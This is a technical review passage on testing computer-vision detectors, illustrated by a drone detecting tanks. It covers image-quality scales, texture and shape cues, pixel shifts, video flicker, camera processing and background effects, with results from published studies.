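*Ground sampling distance* (GSD) is the width of ground, in meters, that one pixel covers, corrected for the viewing angle. Doubling the GSD lowers the rating by one level.

*Relative edge response* (RER) measures sharpness. It is the share of the brightness change between a dark area and a bright one that occurs within one pixel at their border. The logarithm of RER is 0 for a perfectly sharp edge, which has an RER of 1, and negative for blurrier edges, so blur lowers an image's score.

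The *signal-difference-to-noise ratio* (SDNR) is the difference in signal between a surface that reflects 15 percent of the light and one that reflects 7 percent, divided by the noise. Many publications call it the signal-to-noise ratio, a different quantity that is usually much larger, and Valenzuela and Reyes warn that using this name causes mistakes.

The term in square brackets, which makes the penalty for blur depend on noise, is 0.37 for the noisiest images used to develop the equation and 0.07 for the cleanest. This makes sense for human analysts, who can sharpen a clean image but would amplify the noise if they sharpened a grainy one. The fourth-power term subtracts a negligible amount for moderate blur and 0.13 levels for the blurriest images in the set. The last term directly subtracts between 0.07 and 0.44 levels for noise.

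When the drone's camera looks straight down from 2 km, the GSD is 0.27 meters. With average values for sharpness (0.41) and noise (10.6), the equation gives a rating of 5.7. At 1 km, the rating rises to 6.7.

Version 5 is a response surface with three factors. Its developers fitted the constants to analysts' ratings of 49 airborne images, with ground sampling distances from 0.08 to 1.4 meters. The older version 4 used 359 images and included terms for sharpening, but Valenzuela and Reyes found that it overestimates the benefit of image processing. Neither version has a term for the target or its background. This is reasonable for a scale that rates cameras, since the same camera will photograph different backgrounds, such as sand and scrub.

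### Neural networks on human scales

Jaffe, Zelinski and Sakla (2019), in *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared the equation with how well networks of the time performed. They took satellite images of 35 kinds of places, such as swimming pools, race tracks and solar farms, and simulated how the images would look through telescopes of different focal lengths. A longer focal length spreads the scene over more pixels, but each pixel receives less light, so the image becomes noisier. For each setting, they trained a network on the simulated images and tested how well it recognized the places.

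The main network performed best at a focal length of about 0.5 meters, while the predicted NIIRS rating peaked at a longer one. Three of the four network designs had the same optimum, and the fourth peaked at 0.6 meters. The kind of place mattered much more than the network design. The best focal length was 0.3 meters for swimming pools and 0.8 meters for solar farms, so no single quality score can rank these cameras correctly for both. Jaffe and colleagues suggest that the networks recognized pools by their color, which survives at low resolution, and solar farms by their grid pattern, which is lost.

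A network trained only on everyday photographs followed the NIIRS curve more closely, but it was much worse at recognizing the places. Training on satellite images improved its performance but made it follow the human scale less closely. Most of the simulated telescopes had optics outside the range the equation is meant to cover, so some of the mismatch may come from the equation itself.

The GIQE's variables may suit computer vision even if its constants do not. In *Image quality and computer vision performance*, Bergstrom and Messinger (2023) used the GIQE to model how distortions affect computer vision. In *Image quality and object detection performance* (2024), they varied resolution, blur and noise, measured the mAP of object detectors, and assessed whether an equation of the GIQE's form could describe the results. Bergstrom (2023) concluded in a doctoral dissertation, *Understanding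 Image Quality for Deep Learning-Based Computer Vision*, that this form can predict how neural networks perform on degraded images. Other equations without the GIQE's long history generally did as well or better, and the GIQE's older form sometimes handled blur better than version 5.

Performance changed fairly smoothly with blur and noise, which supports interpolation. It also stayed high on poor images if the networks had trained on similar ones. A threshold for image quality therefore applies only to a particular trained model, and retraining can change it.

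In *Quantifying image quality attributes for training and testing of machine learning methods*, Naeem, Vilt and colleagues (2024) are much less favorable to NIIRS, describing its relationship with machine learning performance as "weak at best". Their view is notable because one of them, John Irvine, wrote an overview of NIIRS in 1997. The team instead measured color diversity, edge density and the amount of texture in each set of images. Models generally performed better on test sets with less of each, and training on more complex images seemed to make them more resilient.

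These results conflict less than they seem to, because Bergstrom and Messinger changed image quality in controlled steps while keeping the content the same, whereas Naeem and colleagues compared sets of images with different content. A quality scale can predict how much blurring a photograph of a tank will reduce a detector's performance, yet be nearly useless for predicting which of two equally sharp photographs the detector will fail on. Testers need the second kind of prediction to explain within-cell variation.

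The most recent evidence comes from *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026), which used 47 satellite scenes with more than 24,000 labelled ships. The researchers trained three small detectors separately for each combination of pixel size, blur and noise. Pixel size had the most consistent effect. YOLOv5s and YOLOX-S had higher average precision with 1-meter pixels than with 2-meter pixels in every matched comparison, by an average of 6.7 and 5.0 percentage points respectively. NanoDet did better with 1-meter pixels in 22 of 23 comparisons.

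Blur and noise had less regular effects. With 1-meter pixels, cutting the contrast of the finest detail by a factor of 50 lowered YOLOv5s's score only from 0.412 to 0.327. NanoDet's score rose from 0.258 to 0.296 when the noise increased from one setting to another. The researchers trained each detector only once per setting, so chance may explain such reversals. Severe blur and severe noise together hurt all three detectors most. A 1997 study that Sjaardema and colleagues cite found a similar interaction in people.

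Bergstrom found performance "relatively insensitive to resolution under a range of conditions", which seems to conflict with the ship results. Target size probably explains the difference. Halving the resolution should matter little for a truck that spans 200 pixels but a great deal for a boat that spans 10.

### One small drone and two backgrounds

In *Evaluation of the required optical resolution for deep learning-based long-range UAV detection*, Ojdanić, Paternoster and colleagues (2024) measured what a resolution scale can miss. They filmed a DJI Mini 2, a drone 289 mm wide, through a telescope at distances from about 500 to 2,500 meters. At each distance they also filmed a chart of black and white bars. The narrowest bars that were still distinguishable gave the resolution at that distance, including the blur from the air.

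The researchers further trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on about 14,000 drone images. At each distance, they recorded the drone for 10 seconds against a clear background and 10 seconds against a complex one. They kept every sixth frame, or about 100 frames per clip, and calculated mAP with an overlap threshold of 0.5.

Against the clear background, mAP stayed above 0.9 out to 2,222 meters. At that distance, the narrowest visible bars were 38 mm wide, so the drone spanned about 7.5 of them. Against the complex background, mAP stayed above 0.9 only out to 1,167 meters, where the narrowest visible bars were 9.3 mm wide and the drone spanned 31. The detector needed about four times as many resolved bars across the drone when the background was complex, or more than 15 of Johnson's cycles instead of under 4.

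A test plan that listed range, weather and drone type would have no factor for this difference. Testers who used only clear sky would conclude that the system is reliable out to 2.2 km, almost twice the distance at which it was reliable against the complex background. The oldest weakness of these scales evidently applies to neural networks too. The effect of the background is about as large as the one Schmieder and Weathersby measured for people, whose N₅₀ rose fivefold from low to high clutter.

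The size of the shift depends on how one measures resolution. Each pixel of this camera covers 2.8 millionths of a radian, so the drone was about 88 pixels wide at 1,167 meters and 46 pixels wide at 2,222 meters. The requirement only doubled when measured in pixels on target. The rest of the fourfold difference comes from blur, since the smallest angle the telescope could resolve was twice as large at the longer distance. Two drones that span the same number of pixels can therefore differ a lot in visible detail, which a tester who counts only pixels will miss.

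The exact factor of four may not generalize, because the study used one detector, one type of drone and one telescope. The footage covers only about ten distances, so each threshold could lie anywhere between two neighboring distances. The 100 frames from each clip are also far from independent. The single label "complex" covers whatever was behind the drone that day, and another complex background might have required 15 bars or 60.

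### Adapting the scales to machines

Despite these problems, apparent size is a good enough predictor to keep. It explained the pattern in the tower data when range could not, and pixel size was the factor that most reliably affected the ship detectors. It also has a physical basis, since geometry predicts how many pixels a tank will cover at any range, and optics predicts much of the blur.

Testers can replace the human part of these scales with measurements of their own detector. They would still calculate resolved cycles or pixels on target, then run the detector on images with many different values of either measure and fit a new V₅₀ and slope. Some of the software for this already exists. NRTK's *Demonstrating Resolution and Noise Transformations*, a tutorial for an open-source testing toolkit, simulates a change of camera by altering physical parameters such as the sensor's pixel size,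 then calculates a detector's mAP on the altered images. It relies on pyBSM, the sensor model that Jaffe and colleagues used to calculate NIIRS ratings.

Such simulations can make an image worse but not better, so testers have to start with images at least as sharp as any they want to simulate. The tutorial treats the detector's output on the original image as the truth. The tutorial's score therefore measures whether the detector changes its answers as the image deteriorates, and a tank that the detector missed in the original never counts as a miss. For a real calibration, people would have to label the targets.

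Counting a target's pixels in the recorded images is also safer than calculating them from the range. *Comparison of Theoretical and Experimental Pixel-on-Target Metrics for Early UAV Detection* tested both methods on drones up to 900 meters away, using a visible-light camera and an infrared one, and found that they gave different results under field conditions.

The benefit is greatest when equipment changes. If the army fits its drone with a lens of twice the focal length, a tank at 4 km will cover the same 26 pixels from end to end as it does now at 2 km. Testers could then predict much of the new performance from the old results, after allowing for the extra haze and any difference in blur. If the plan recorded only range, 2 km would correspond to a different pixel count with each lens. But a pixel threshold fitted to tanks on bare sand would still be wrong for tanks in scrub.

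## Texture, local shape and small pixel changes

Two tanks that cover the same number of pixels can look very different to a detector. One may have clean green paint, while the other has dust on its hull and a net over its turret. The drone's test plan records both as "tank", because target type describes the vehicle, not the visual evidence the detector uses to recognize it.

An image can contain several kinds of evidence about what an object is. *Texture* is a fine pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur, gravel or camouflage. *Local shape* is the form of small parts, such as a road wheel or the end of a gun barrel. *Global shape* is the outline of the whole object and the arrangement of its parts. People can recognize a tank from its silhouette alone, while networks can often recognize objects from small patches of an image. Brendel and Bethge built networks called BagNets,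 which can't relate distant parts of an image to each other. One BagNet, limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, had the right answer among its top five guesses out of 1,000 classes for 70 percent of ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50, an ordinary network, did so for 93 percent.

Image classifiers give one label to a whole image and draw no boxes. In *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024), Hoak and McDaniel found that they learn some obvious associations, such as a waffled texture with waffle irons, and some less obvious ones, such as polka dots with shower curtains.

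### The cue-conflict experiment

The best-known evidence comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, slide small filters across an image. The researchers first tested silhouettes and line drawings, which people recognized much better than the networks did. But the networks had never seen such images in training, so they might have failed because the images were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore made images that looked more natural but in which the shape and texture matched different objects.

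The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, car and knife, and 48 photographs of textures, three per category. The animal textures were mostly patches of skin or fur, and the textures for manufactured objects were often many copies of the object side by side. All four networks in the experiment classified all these photographs correctly. The researchers then used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, to produce 1,280 mixed images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

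People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, then a flash of visual noise, and then classified the image by clicking one of 16 icons. The networks classified the same images. *Shape bias* is the number of answers that matched the shape, divided by the number that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9 percent for people, 42.9 percent for AlexNet, 31.2 percent for GoogLeNet, 22.1 percent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 percent for VGG-16. All four networks matched the texture more often than the shape, for example by answering "elephant" where people answered "cat".

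Geirhos and colleagues also showed that training could reverse the bias toward texture. They repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81 percent. They also used their networks as the feature-extracting layers of the Faster R-CNN detector. Training the network on both original and repainted images, with a final round on the originals, raised the detector's mAP from 0.707 to 0.751. Training it on repainted images alone gave an mAP of 0.706, so a strong shape bias was not enough to improve detection.

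*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes a 2021 comparison of 52 networks. Some modern networks, including those trained on images with captions, had a stronger shape bias than their predecessors, but they were still far more texture-biased than people.

### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that a forced choice between two cues shows which one a network favors when they conflict, but not whether it needs that cue to recognize ordinary images. The paper also objects to the test images, whose textures carried color and pieces of outline and covered the background. In an image of an airplane with the texture of clocks, the clock pattern filled the sky as well, so a network that adds up evidence over the whole image would find more evidence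 for the clock. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid broke up local shape too. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that preserves strong edges, and removed color by converting the images to grayscale. Twenty people classified the images by choosing from written category names, and each saw only one version of each photograph. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

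| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| CLIP ViT (trained with captions) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 percent of its accuracy when its images lost much of their texture, but only 28 percent when the tiles were small enough to break up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Both ResNet-50s in the table have the same architecture, so the rise from 28 to 62 percent comes from the training method.

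Comparing columns is riskier than comparing rows, because the alterations were not equally severe. By the researchers' measurements, the 6 by 6 shuffle left 18 percent of the original shape score, while a nearly identical smoothing filter left 52 percent of the texture score. This difference may explain part of the gap between 28 and 80 percent. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles, which could cause a network to make errors for reasons unrelated to shape.

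*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports further problems with the original images. Even people often disagreed about which texture an image contained. When networks could choose from all their usual labels, they named the shape correctly only 4 percent of the time and the texture 21 percent. The shape bias ratio also does not show such low scores, since a network that recognizes 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same ratio as one that recognizes 80 and 20 percent.

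Kim and colleagues made clearer images of 20 categories, half recognizable mainly by shape (such as hourglasses) and half by texture (such as strawberries). On these, a ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.77 on the older images. The 0.49 surely depends on which categories they chose. Still, the claim that convolutional networks have a built-in texture bias now looks wrong. The cues a network needs depend heavily on its training and on the images it has to classify.

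### Vehicles seen from above

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on five collections of high-resolution overhead images. Weakening texture substantially reduced accuracy on all five, much more than on ordinary photographs, while disrupting shape did less harm. Removing color also had a noticeable effect. Texture probably matters more in these images because many of the classes, such as fields and residential areas, are patterns that cover the ground.

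These results may not apply to the drone's detector, because a tank is a compact object with a definite outline. But at long range the detector receives little of that outline's detail. At 2 km, where a pixel covers 0.27 meters, a road wheel 0.7 meters across spans fewer than three pixels. The detector may have to rely more on the vehicle's general color and roughness at 2 km than at 1 km. If so, a new paint scheme or a coat of mud would harm detection more at long range, and a plan that varied range but not paint would miss this interaction.

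There is little direct evidence on this, because the experiments above tested classifiers, and none used military vehicles or thermal images. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) tested detectors of everyday objects. It swapped patches within an object until the object's overall shape was barely recognizable. In most categories, the detector still made the same prediction with similar confidence. One detector that had mistaken a shark for an airplane still did so after the swaps. The paper attributes this to texture, but swapping a few patches leaves many small parts whole, so local shape would explain the result equally well.

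Testers can run a version of this experiment on their own detector by smoothing the pixels inside each tank's box, or turning them gray, while leaving the background alone, and measuring how far detection probability falls. A large drop would be a reason to vary paint, dirt and netting in the field trial. Annotators can also record differences in texture by hand, as they did for ImageNet-X, a labelled collection of everyday photographs.

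### A shift of one pixel

Some changes are too small for any test plan to list. For example, if a drone's camera turns very slightly, a tank in the image moves one pixel to the left. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so one might expect this shift not to affect it.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, explain why this expectation fails. Most networks save computation by repeatedly discarding some of the filter values they have calculated. Suppose a filter produces a large value only when a road wheel is exactly centered under it, and the next layer keeps every second value. The large value is kept when the wheel is centered on an even-numbered pixel, but shifting the wheel by one pixel discards it. In one network that Azulay and Weiss examined, these steps reduced the resolution by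 a factor of 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 was certain to leave the result unchanged. Training on shifted images helped only with images similar to the training set.

The most widely quoted result of their paper is that a one-pixel shift could change a network's top label up to 30 percent of the time. They got this result by shrinking photographs and pasting them onto a black background, which is unlike anything in the training data. With ordinary crops, the label changed about 5 to 14 percent of the time.

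Recent networks are less sensitive to small pixel changes, but still affected by them. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated a slight turn of the camera by moving the crop one pixel within a larger photograph. A random shift changed the label for 5.5 percent of images with ResNet-50, 2.4 percent with DINOv2 and 2.1 percent with the large version of ConvNeXt. With the most harmful one-pixel shift for each image, the figures rose to 13.6, 6.6 and 5.7 percent. *Adversarial examples*, images that an attacker has altered almost invisibly to cause an error, come from a much more extensive search. They prove that tiny changes can alter an output, but they don't show how often natural changes do so, because the attacker looks for the worst change.

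Better design can remove much of this sensitivity. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a redesigned network whose predicted label stayed the same after 99.2 percent of random whole-pixel shifts, compared with 83.7 percent for the standard version, with no loss of accuracy. However, these shifts wrapped around, so pixels leaving one side of the image reappeared on the other. When a real camera moves, new scenery enters at the edge of the image, and Shifman and Weiss found that this can disturb even networks designed to handle wrapped shifts.

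In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) placed each COCO image in a black frame at four positions, at most one pixel apart in each direction. They calculated mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5 twice, once using the best position for each image and once using the worst. Faster R-CNN scored 0.621 with the best positions and 0.557 with the worst, a difference of 6.4 points. The difference was 5.1 points for RetinaNet and 8.1 for CenterNet. Blurring the features slightly before downsampling them reduced the difference by about 30 percent in the two detectors they retrained this way.

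When shifts of up to 15 pixels were allowed, RetinaNet's difference grew to 21.5 points on a sample of 100 images. Part of this growth is a selection effect, because the best and worst of 256 positions will lie further apart than the best and worst of four. The score on unshifted images was near the middle of the range in each case. In a field trial, the target's position on the pixel grid is practically random, so it adds scatter to the results without changing the average.

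Larger changes to the target have clearer effects on the average. *ContextShift* (2026) edited images by moving, shrinking or rotating objects and averaged the results over several detectors. Moving objects cut the number of predictions by 9.3 percent. Shrinking them about doubled the number of misses, as one would expect from a test of range. Rotating them did the most damage overall, cutting predictions by 30 percent, although their size and position stayed the same. The drone's plan includes range but not the direction the vehicle points. That omission may matter less for a detector trained on overhead images, where vehicles point in every direction.

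### Flicker between video frames

On video, a detector can briefly miss an object that is still in view. *Albireo* (2026) attributes this *flicker* to partial occlusion, changes in lighting or scale, and motion blur, any of which can push the detector's confidence in an object below the cutoff. *COVTrack++* (2026) shows flicker between frames that look nearly the same. A slight difference in weather can have the same effect. In an example from *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025), software removed haze from an image before a YOLOv8 detector processed it. The detector found a car at one haze density but missed it at a slightly different one. Both densities would fall under the level "haze" in the drone's test plan.

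Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, measured how much errors vary between neighboring frames. They picked one frame from each of 1,109 videos, along with up to 20 frames within about 0.3 seconds of it. Human reviewers removed frames in which the object or background had visibly changed. The researchers then replaced each chosen frame with the neighbor on which the detector did worst. The mAP of three detectors fell from 0.628 to 0.488, from 0.631 to 0.506 and from 0.794 to 0.637. Picking the worst frame exaggerates the average loss a user would see, but the drops show how much an error can depend on when the camera takes the image.

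A detection probability calculated over all frames doesn't reveal flicker. *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (2016) proposes measuring it with *fragment error*, which is the number of switches between found and missed for each object, divided by the number of frames minus one and then averaged over objects. Suppose a tank is visible in 11 frames and the detector finds it in frames 1 to 4, 6 to 8 and 11. The detection probability is 8/11, or 73 percent, and the fragment error is 4/10. A detector that found the tank in the first eight frames and missed it in the last three would have the same detection probability but a fragment error of only 1/10. If the drone raises an alarm after five detections in a row, it would do so only with the second detector. Fragment error is also zero for a detector that never finds the tank, so testers need both numbers.

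Video software can fill short gaps in detection. *Albireo* keeps a recently confident detection for up to two missed frames. Such smoothing over time can hide many brief misses from the operator, but it can't help with a tank that the detector misses for the entire pass. Testers therefore need to know whether they are scoring the raw detector or the whole system.

### Camera settings, processing and compression

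Before a detector receives an image, the camera sets the exposure through the aperture, the shutter speed and the sensor's amplification. Its processor then fills in the missing colors at each pixel (*demosaicing*), balances the colors, adjusts brightness, reduces noise and sharpens edges. *FreqAdapt* (2026) notes that designers tuned these steps to please human viewers and that the steps can lose information a detector needs. According to *Spatial-Frequency Aware for Object Detection in RAW Image* (2025), Buckler and colleagues found that demosaicing and gamma correction, a non-linear brightness adjustment, were the two critical steps for image classification.

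Camera exposure can have a very large effect on accuracy. For *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) printed 20 ImageNet photographs, photographed the prints under five light levels with automatic exposure and 27 manual settings, and ran 12 classifiers on the results. With small prints, average accuracy was 54 percent with automatic exposure and 31 percent with a randomly chosen manual setting. It reached 79 percent with the best setting for each image and classifier, but that figure is inflated because the settings were chosen after the results were known. Larger prints raised accuracy with automatic exposure to 86 percent, probably in large part because they put more pixels on each object.

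The same study shows the risk of relying on one test setup. Lens, a method for choosing the exposure automatically, had beaten ordinary automatic exposure by 49 to 28 percent on these 20 images in an existing benchmark of reprinted photographs. In all four of the new setups, it did slightly worse than automatic exposure.

Changes in processing can also alter individual results while leaving the average almost the same. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, photographed the same pictures on a screen with five phones and ran one classifier on all the photographs. Accuracy was between 59 and 64 percent on every phone, but for 14 to 17 percent of the pictures, the classifier was right with at least one phone and wrong with another. When they processed the same raw photographs with two different programs, accuracy was 50 percent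 with the first and 55 percent with the second, but 14 percent of the photographs changed between right and wrong. About 9 percent were right only with the second program and 5 percent only with the first.

Detectors may cope reasonably well with a change of camera. *UniISP* (2026) reports that a detector whose image processing was trained on a Sony sensor scored 0.321 mAP on low-light outdoor images from a Nikon, about 2 points below the same type of detector working from the Nikon's raw data.

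Compression matters particularly for a drone that sends its video over a radio link. Cidon and colleagues found that accuracy stayed between 54.0 and 54.5 percent as they lowered the quality setting of JPEG, a common image format, from 100 to 50, although answers on 7.6 percent of photographs changed between right and wrong. Reich, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *A Perspective on Deep Vision Performance with Standard Image and Video Codecs*, found larger losses. A ResNet-50 classifier lost 1.9 points of accuracy at quality 90 and 3.1 at quality 80. Six DETR and Faster R-CNN detectors also got worse, even at high quality settings, and their mAP fell below 0.05 at settings below 5. Reich and colleagues scored the detectors against their output on the uncompressed image, so any change counted as a loss, even if it corrected a mistake.

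The order of compression and shrinking probably explains much of the disagreement about classifiers. Cidon and colleagues compressed large photographs before shrinking them to fit the classifier's input, and shrinking averages out many compression errors. Reich and colleagues shrank the images first and then compressed them. The drone's case is closer to Reich's, because a distant tank that covers 26 pixels has no spare resolution to average out such errors.

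Unlike a target's position on the pixel grid, camera software and compression settings often stay the same throughout a trial. When they do, their effect on the detection probability doesn't average out. Testers should record the software version and compression setting with every image, use video that has passed through the real radio link, and rerun the detector on a sample of raw recordings whenever the manufacturer updates the camera's software.

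## Backgrounds and surroundings

A detector can miss a tank because of pixels outside the tank. In training images taken on an army's training ranges, tanks usually stand among track marks and earth banks. Training can turn any such regularity into a feature, so track marks can become evidence for a tank.

An example with invented numbers shows when the background matters. Suppose track marks appear around 60 percent of the tanks in the training images, but in only 20 percent of similar places without a tank. If the vehicle's own pixels give odds of 50 to 1 that it is a tank, track marks raise the odds to 150 to 1 and their absence lowers them to 25 to 1. The detector should report a tank either way. If the tank is so distant that its own pixels give only even odds, the probability is 75 percent with track marks and 33 percent without them. With a cutoff of 0.5, the detector reports the distant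 tank only when there are track marks. A network doesn't compute these odds explicitly, but training moves its outputs toward similar results. The background should therefore matter most at long range, which would be an interaction between range, a named factor, and background, an unnamed one.

Perception models can use an object's surroundings to recognize it, as people do, and this is not a defect in itself. It helps as long as objects and settings occur together as they did in training.

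### Animals at new camera locations

An early study, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), used 57,868 images from 20 wildlife camera traps in the American Southwest. A camera trap stays in one place and takes pictures when heat or motion triggers it, so its background hardly changes. The researchers trained networks on images from ten of the locations, then tested them on images from the same locations on other days and on images from nine new locations.

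A classifier given whole images misidentified the animal in 19 percent of cases at the old locations and 41 percent at the new ones. When the researchers cropped the images to the animal's bounding box, which removed most of the background, the error rates fell to 8 and 20 percent. The species mix was similar in both groups, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. But the locations also differed in lighting, camera type and camera angle, which cropping doesn't remove.

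Detectors' performance dropped much less at new locations. Faster R-CNN's mAP was about 0.77 at the old locations and 0.71 at the new ones. The cameras took pictures in series of up to five, and when the researchers counted only the most confident box in each series, the scores were about 0.85 at both old and new locations. Finding animals apparently carried over to new places better than classifying them. The drone's detector has to do both, because it must distinguish a tank from an armored personnel carrier.

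More training images from the same locations did little to close the gap. Accuracy on cropped animals at the new locations was 80.6 percent with a quarter of the training images, 83.0 percent with half and 83.4 percent with all of them. Increasing the number of training locations from two to ten didn't help much either, though Beery and colleagues expected that using far more than ten would help.

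A terrain factor would hardly have separated the old locations from the new, because the collection covers mostly semi-arid desert and pinyon-juniper woodland, according to *WildIng* (2026), and the researchers had divided the locations at random. In a follow-up, *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) warned that accuracy can collapse in an entirely new region, where both the species and the backgrounds are unfamiliar. They proposed using a general animal detector everywhere and training a species classifier on a small set of local images.

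### Swapped backgrounds and pasted objects

Researchers cut objects out of photographs and paste them into others to separate the effect of the background from everything else that changes between places. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this with ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. They pasted each object onto a background from either another image of its own class or an image of a random class. Both versions have the same pasting flaws, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of a mismatched background.

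Five networks trained on all of ImageNet scored 6 to 14 percentage points lower with random backgrounds than with backgrounds from the same class. For five trained only on the nine classes, the difference was 13 to 22 points. A ResNet-50 from the first group scored 96 percent on the original photographs, 82 percent with same-class backgrounds and 76 percent with random ones. Pasting the object and removing the original scene therefore accounted for 14 of the 20 points it lost, and the mismatch between object and background accounted for the other six.

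Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified 40 to 50 percent of images correctly, compared with 11 percent for guessing. For 87.5 percent of the objects, Xiao and colleagues could find a background that made a network predict the background's class. Like adversarial examples, these errors come from a search for the worst case. Training on random backgrounds made a network much more robust to mismatches but somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs.

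More accurate networks were generally less sensitive to a mismatched background, and the background may affect strong and weak networks in opposite ways. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks on computer-generated images of 17 rotated objects, including a tank. Weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, while the best networks did better when plain gray replaced the natural background.

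Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) tested object detectors in *The Elephant in the Room* by pasting objects into scenes from MS-COCO. In their best-known example, they moved an elephant around a photograph of a living room. The detector missed the elephant in many positions and labelled it a chair in one. In some positions, the detector also stopped detecting a cup or a book elsewhere in the room.

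Across 29 images, pasting in an object substantially changed the detections of the other objects in 21 percent of positions. Much of this happened because the pasted object covered other objects. Where it covered none, the figure was 4.5 percent. The pasted object's cut edges also look unnatural, which may have affected the detections.

Rosenfeld and colleagues examined in detail a case in which the detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. The label stayed the same when they blacked out everything outside the cat's box, but changed to "cat" when they also blacked out the background inside it. When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". The background inside the box and the scene outside it can therefore both affect the result. So can the step that removes duplicate boxes, because when one box disappears, an overlapping box that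 it had suppressed can reappear. For the drone, a truck parked near a tank could change whether the detector reports the tank, even if the truck hides no part of it.

### Measuring mismatch as a distance

These experiments treat the background as either matching or mismatched. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) instead treats mismatch as a continuous variable. If a single number captures the background's effect, the case for describing images with a few factors becomes much stronger.

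ImageNet-OOC1k starts from ImageNet photographs with exact outlines of the objects. The researchers removed the object from each of 1,137 photographs, used software to fill the hole and checked the result by eye. They also made a library of 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 classes. For the main experiment, they combined 260 of the backgrounds with up to four objects from every class, which gave 953,862 images. They placed the objects at random positions and made them large, initially setting the longer side to 50 to 60 percent of the matching side of the background.

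The distance comes from the last layer of a classifier, which holds a list of weights for each class. The network multiplies an image's features by these weights to get the score for that class. Two classes with similar lists get high scores from similar images. If u and v are the lists for two classes, the distance between the classes is

D = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance between two classes is 0 when their lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 when the lists are at right angles. The researchers calculated the distances in ten classifiers, put them on a common scale and averaged them. The distance between an object and a background is the distance between the object's class and the class of the object removed from that background. For each background, the researchers ranked the classes from nearest to farthest. On a background that once held a jacamar, a tropical bird,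 another kind of bird should rank near the top.

All 35 networks tested became less accurate as the distance grew. Each network's accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the 25 farthest classes than on the 25 nearest, with an average drop of 14.5 points. Networks from families not used to define the distance still dropped by 13.3 points on average, so testing networks on their own distances doesn't fully explain the result.

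The backgrounds also carried information by themselves. On average, six representative networks correctly named the missing object in 13.3 percent of the empty scenes, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Across all 35 networks, about a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one, nine times the share expected by chance.

Distant objects might also have been smaller, closer to the edge or harder to recognize on any background. Bersch and colleagues therefore fitted regressions that controlled for placement and scale and gave every background and every cut-out object its own baseline. The decline remained in all 35 networks, but the average drop shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points, so some of the original effect evidently came from differences between the objects. In a separate sample, controlling for visible seams around the objects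 made almost no difference.

### One factor, but whose?

The smooth decline is useful for parameterizing a detector's inputs. Hundreds of thousands of combinations of object and background fall along one axis, and average accuracy changes gradually along it, as interpolation requires. A tester with such an axis could sample a few distances instead of trying every background.

Distance would predict average accuracy far better than individual errors. If accuracy fell steadily by 14.5 points across the range and averaged anywhere between 20 and 80 percent, distance would account for only about 1 percent of the variance in individual answers. The relationship also varies between backgrounds, and accuracy tended to rise with distance on 76 of the 260. Most of the backgrounds with a strong decline were natural scenes, while flat or rising trends were more common in scenes such as rooms and roads,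 but the reason is unknown.

A more serious problem for test planning is that the decline depends on where the distances come from. Bersch and colleagues sorted the same images by several other measures:

| Source of the distance | Accuracy from nearest to farthest |
|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet classifiers | Falls 14.5 points |
| DINOv1 features with a trained last layer | Falls 8.1 points |
| DINOv2 features with a trained last layer | Falls 10.2 points |
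| MAE features with a trained last layer | Falls 12.5 points |
| Similarity of example photographs | Falls, then ends about 2 points above the start |
| CLIP's comparison of class names | Falls, then ends above the start |
| WordNet, a taxonomy of English words | Falls, then rises again |

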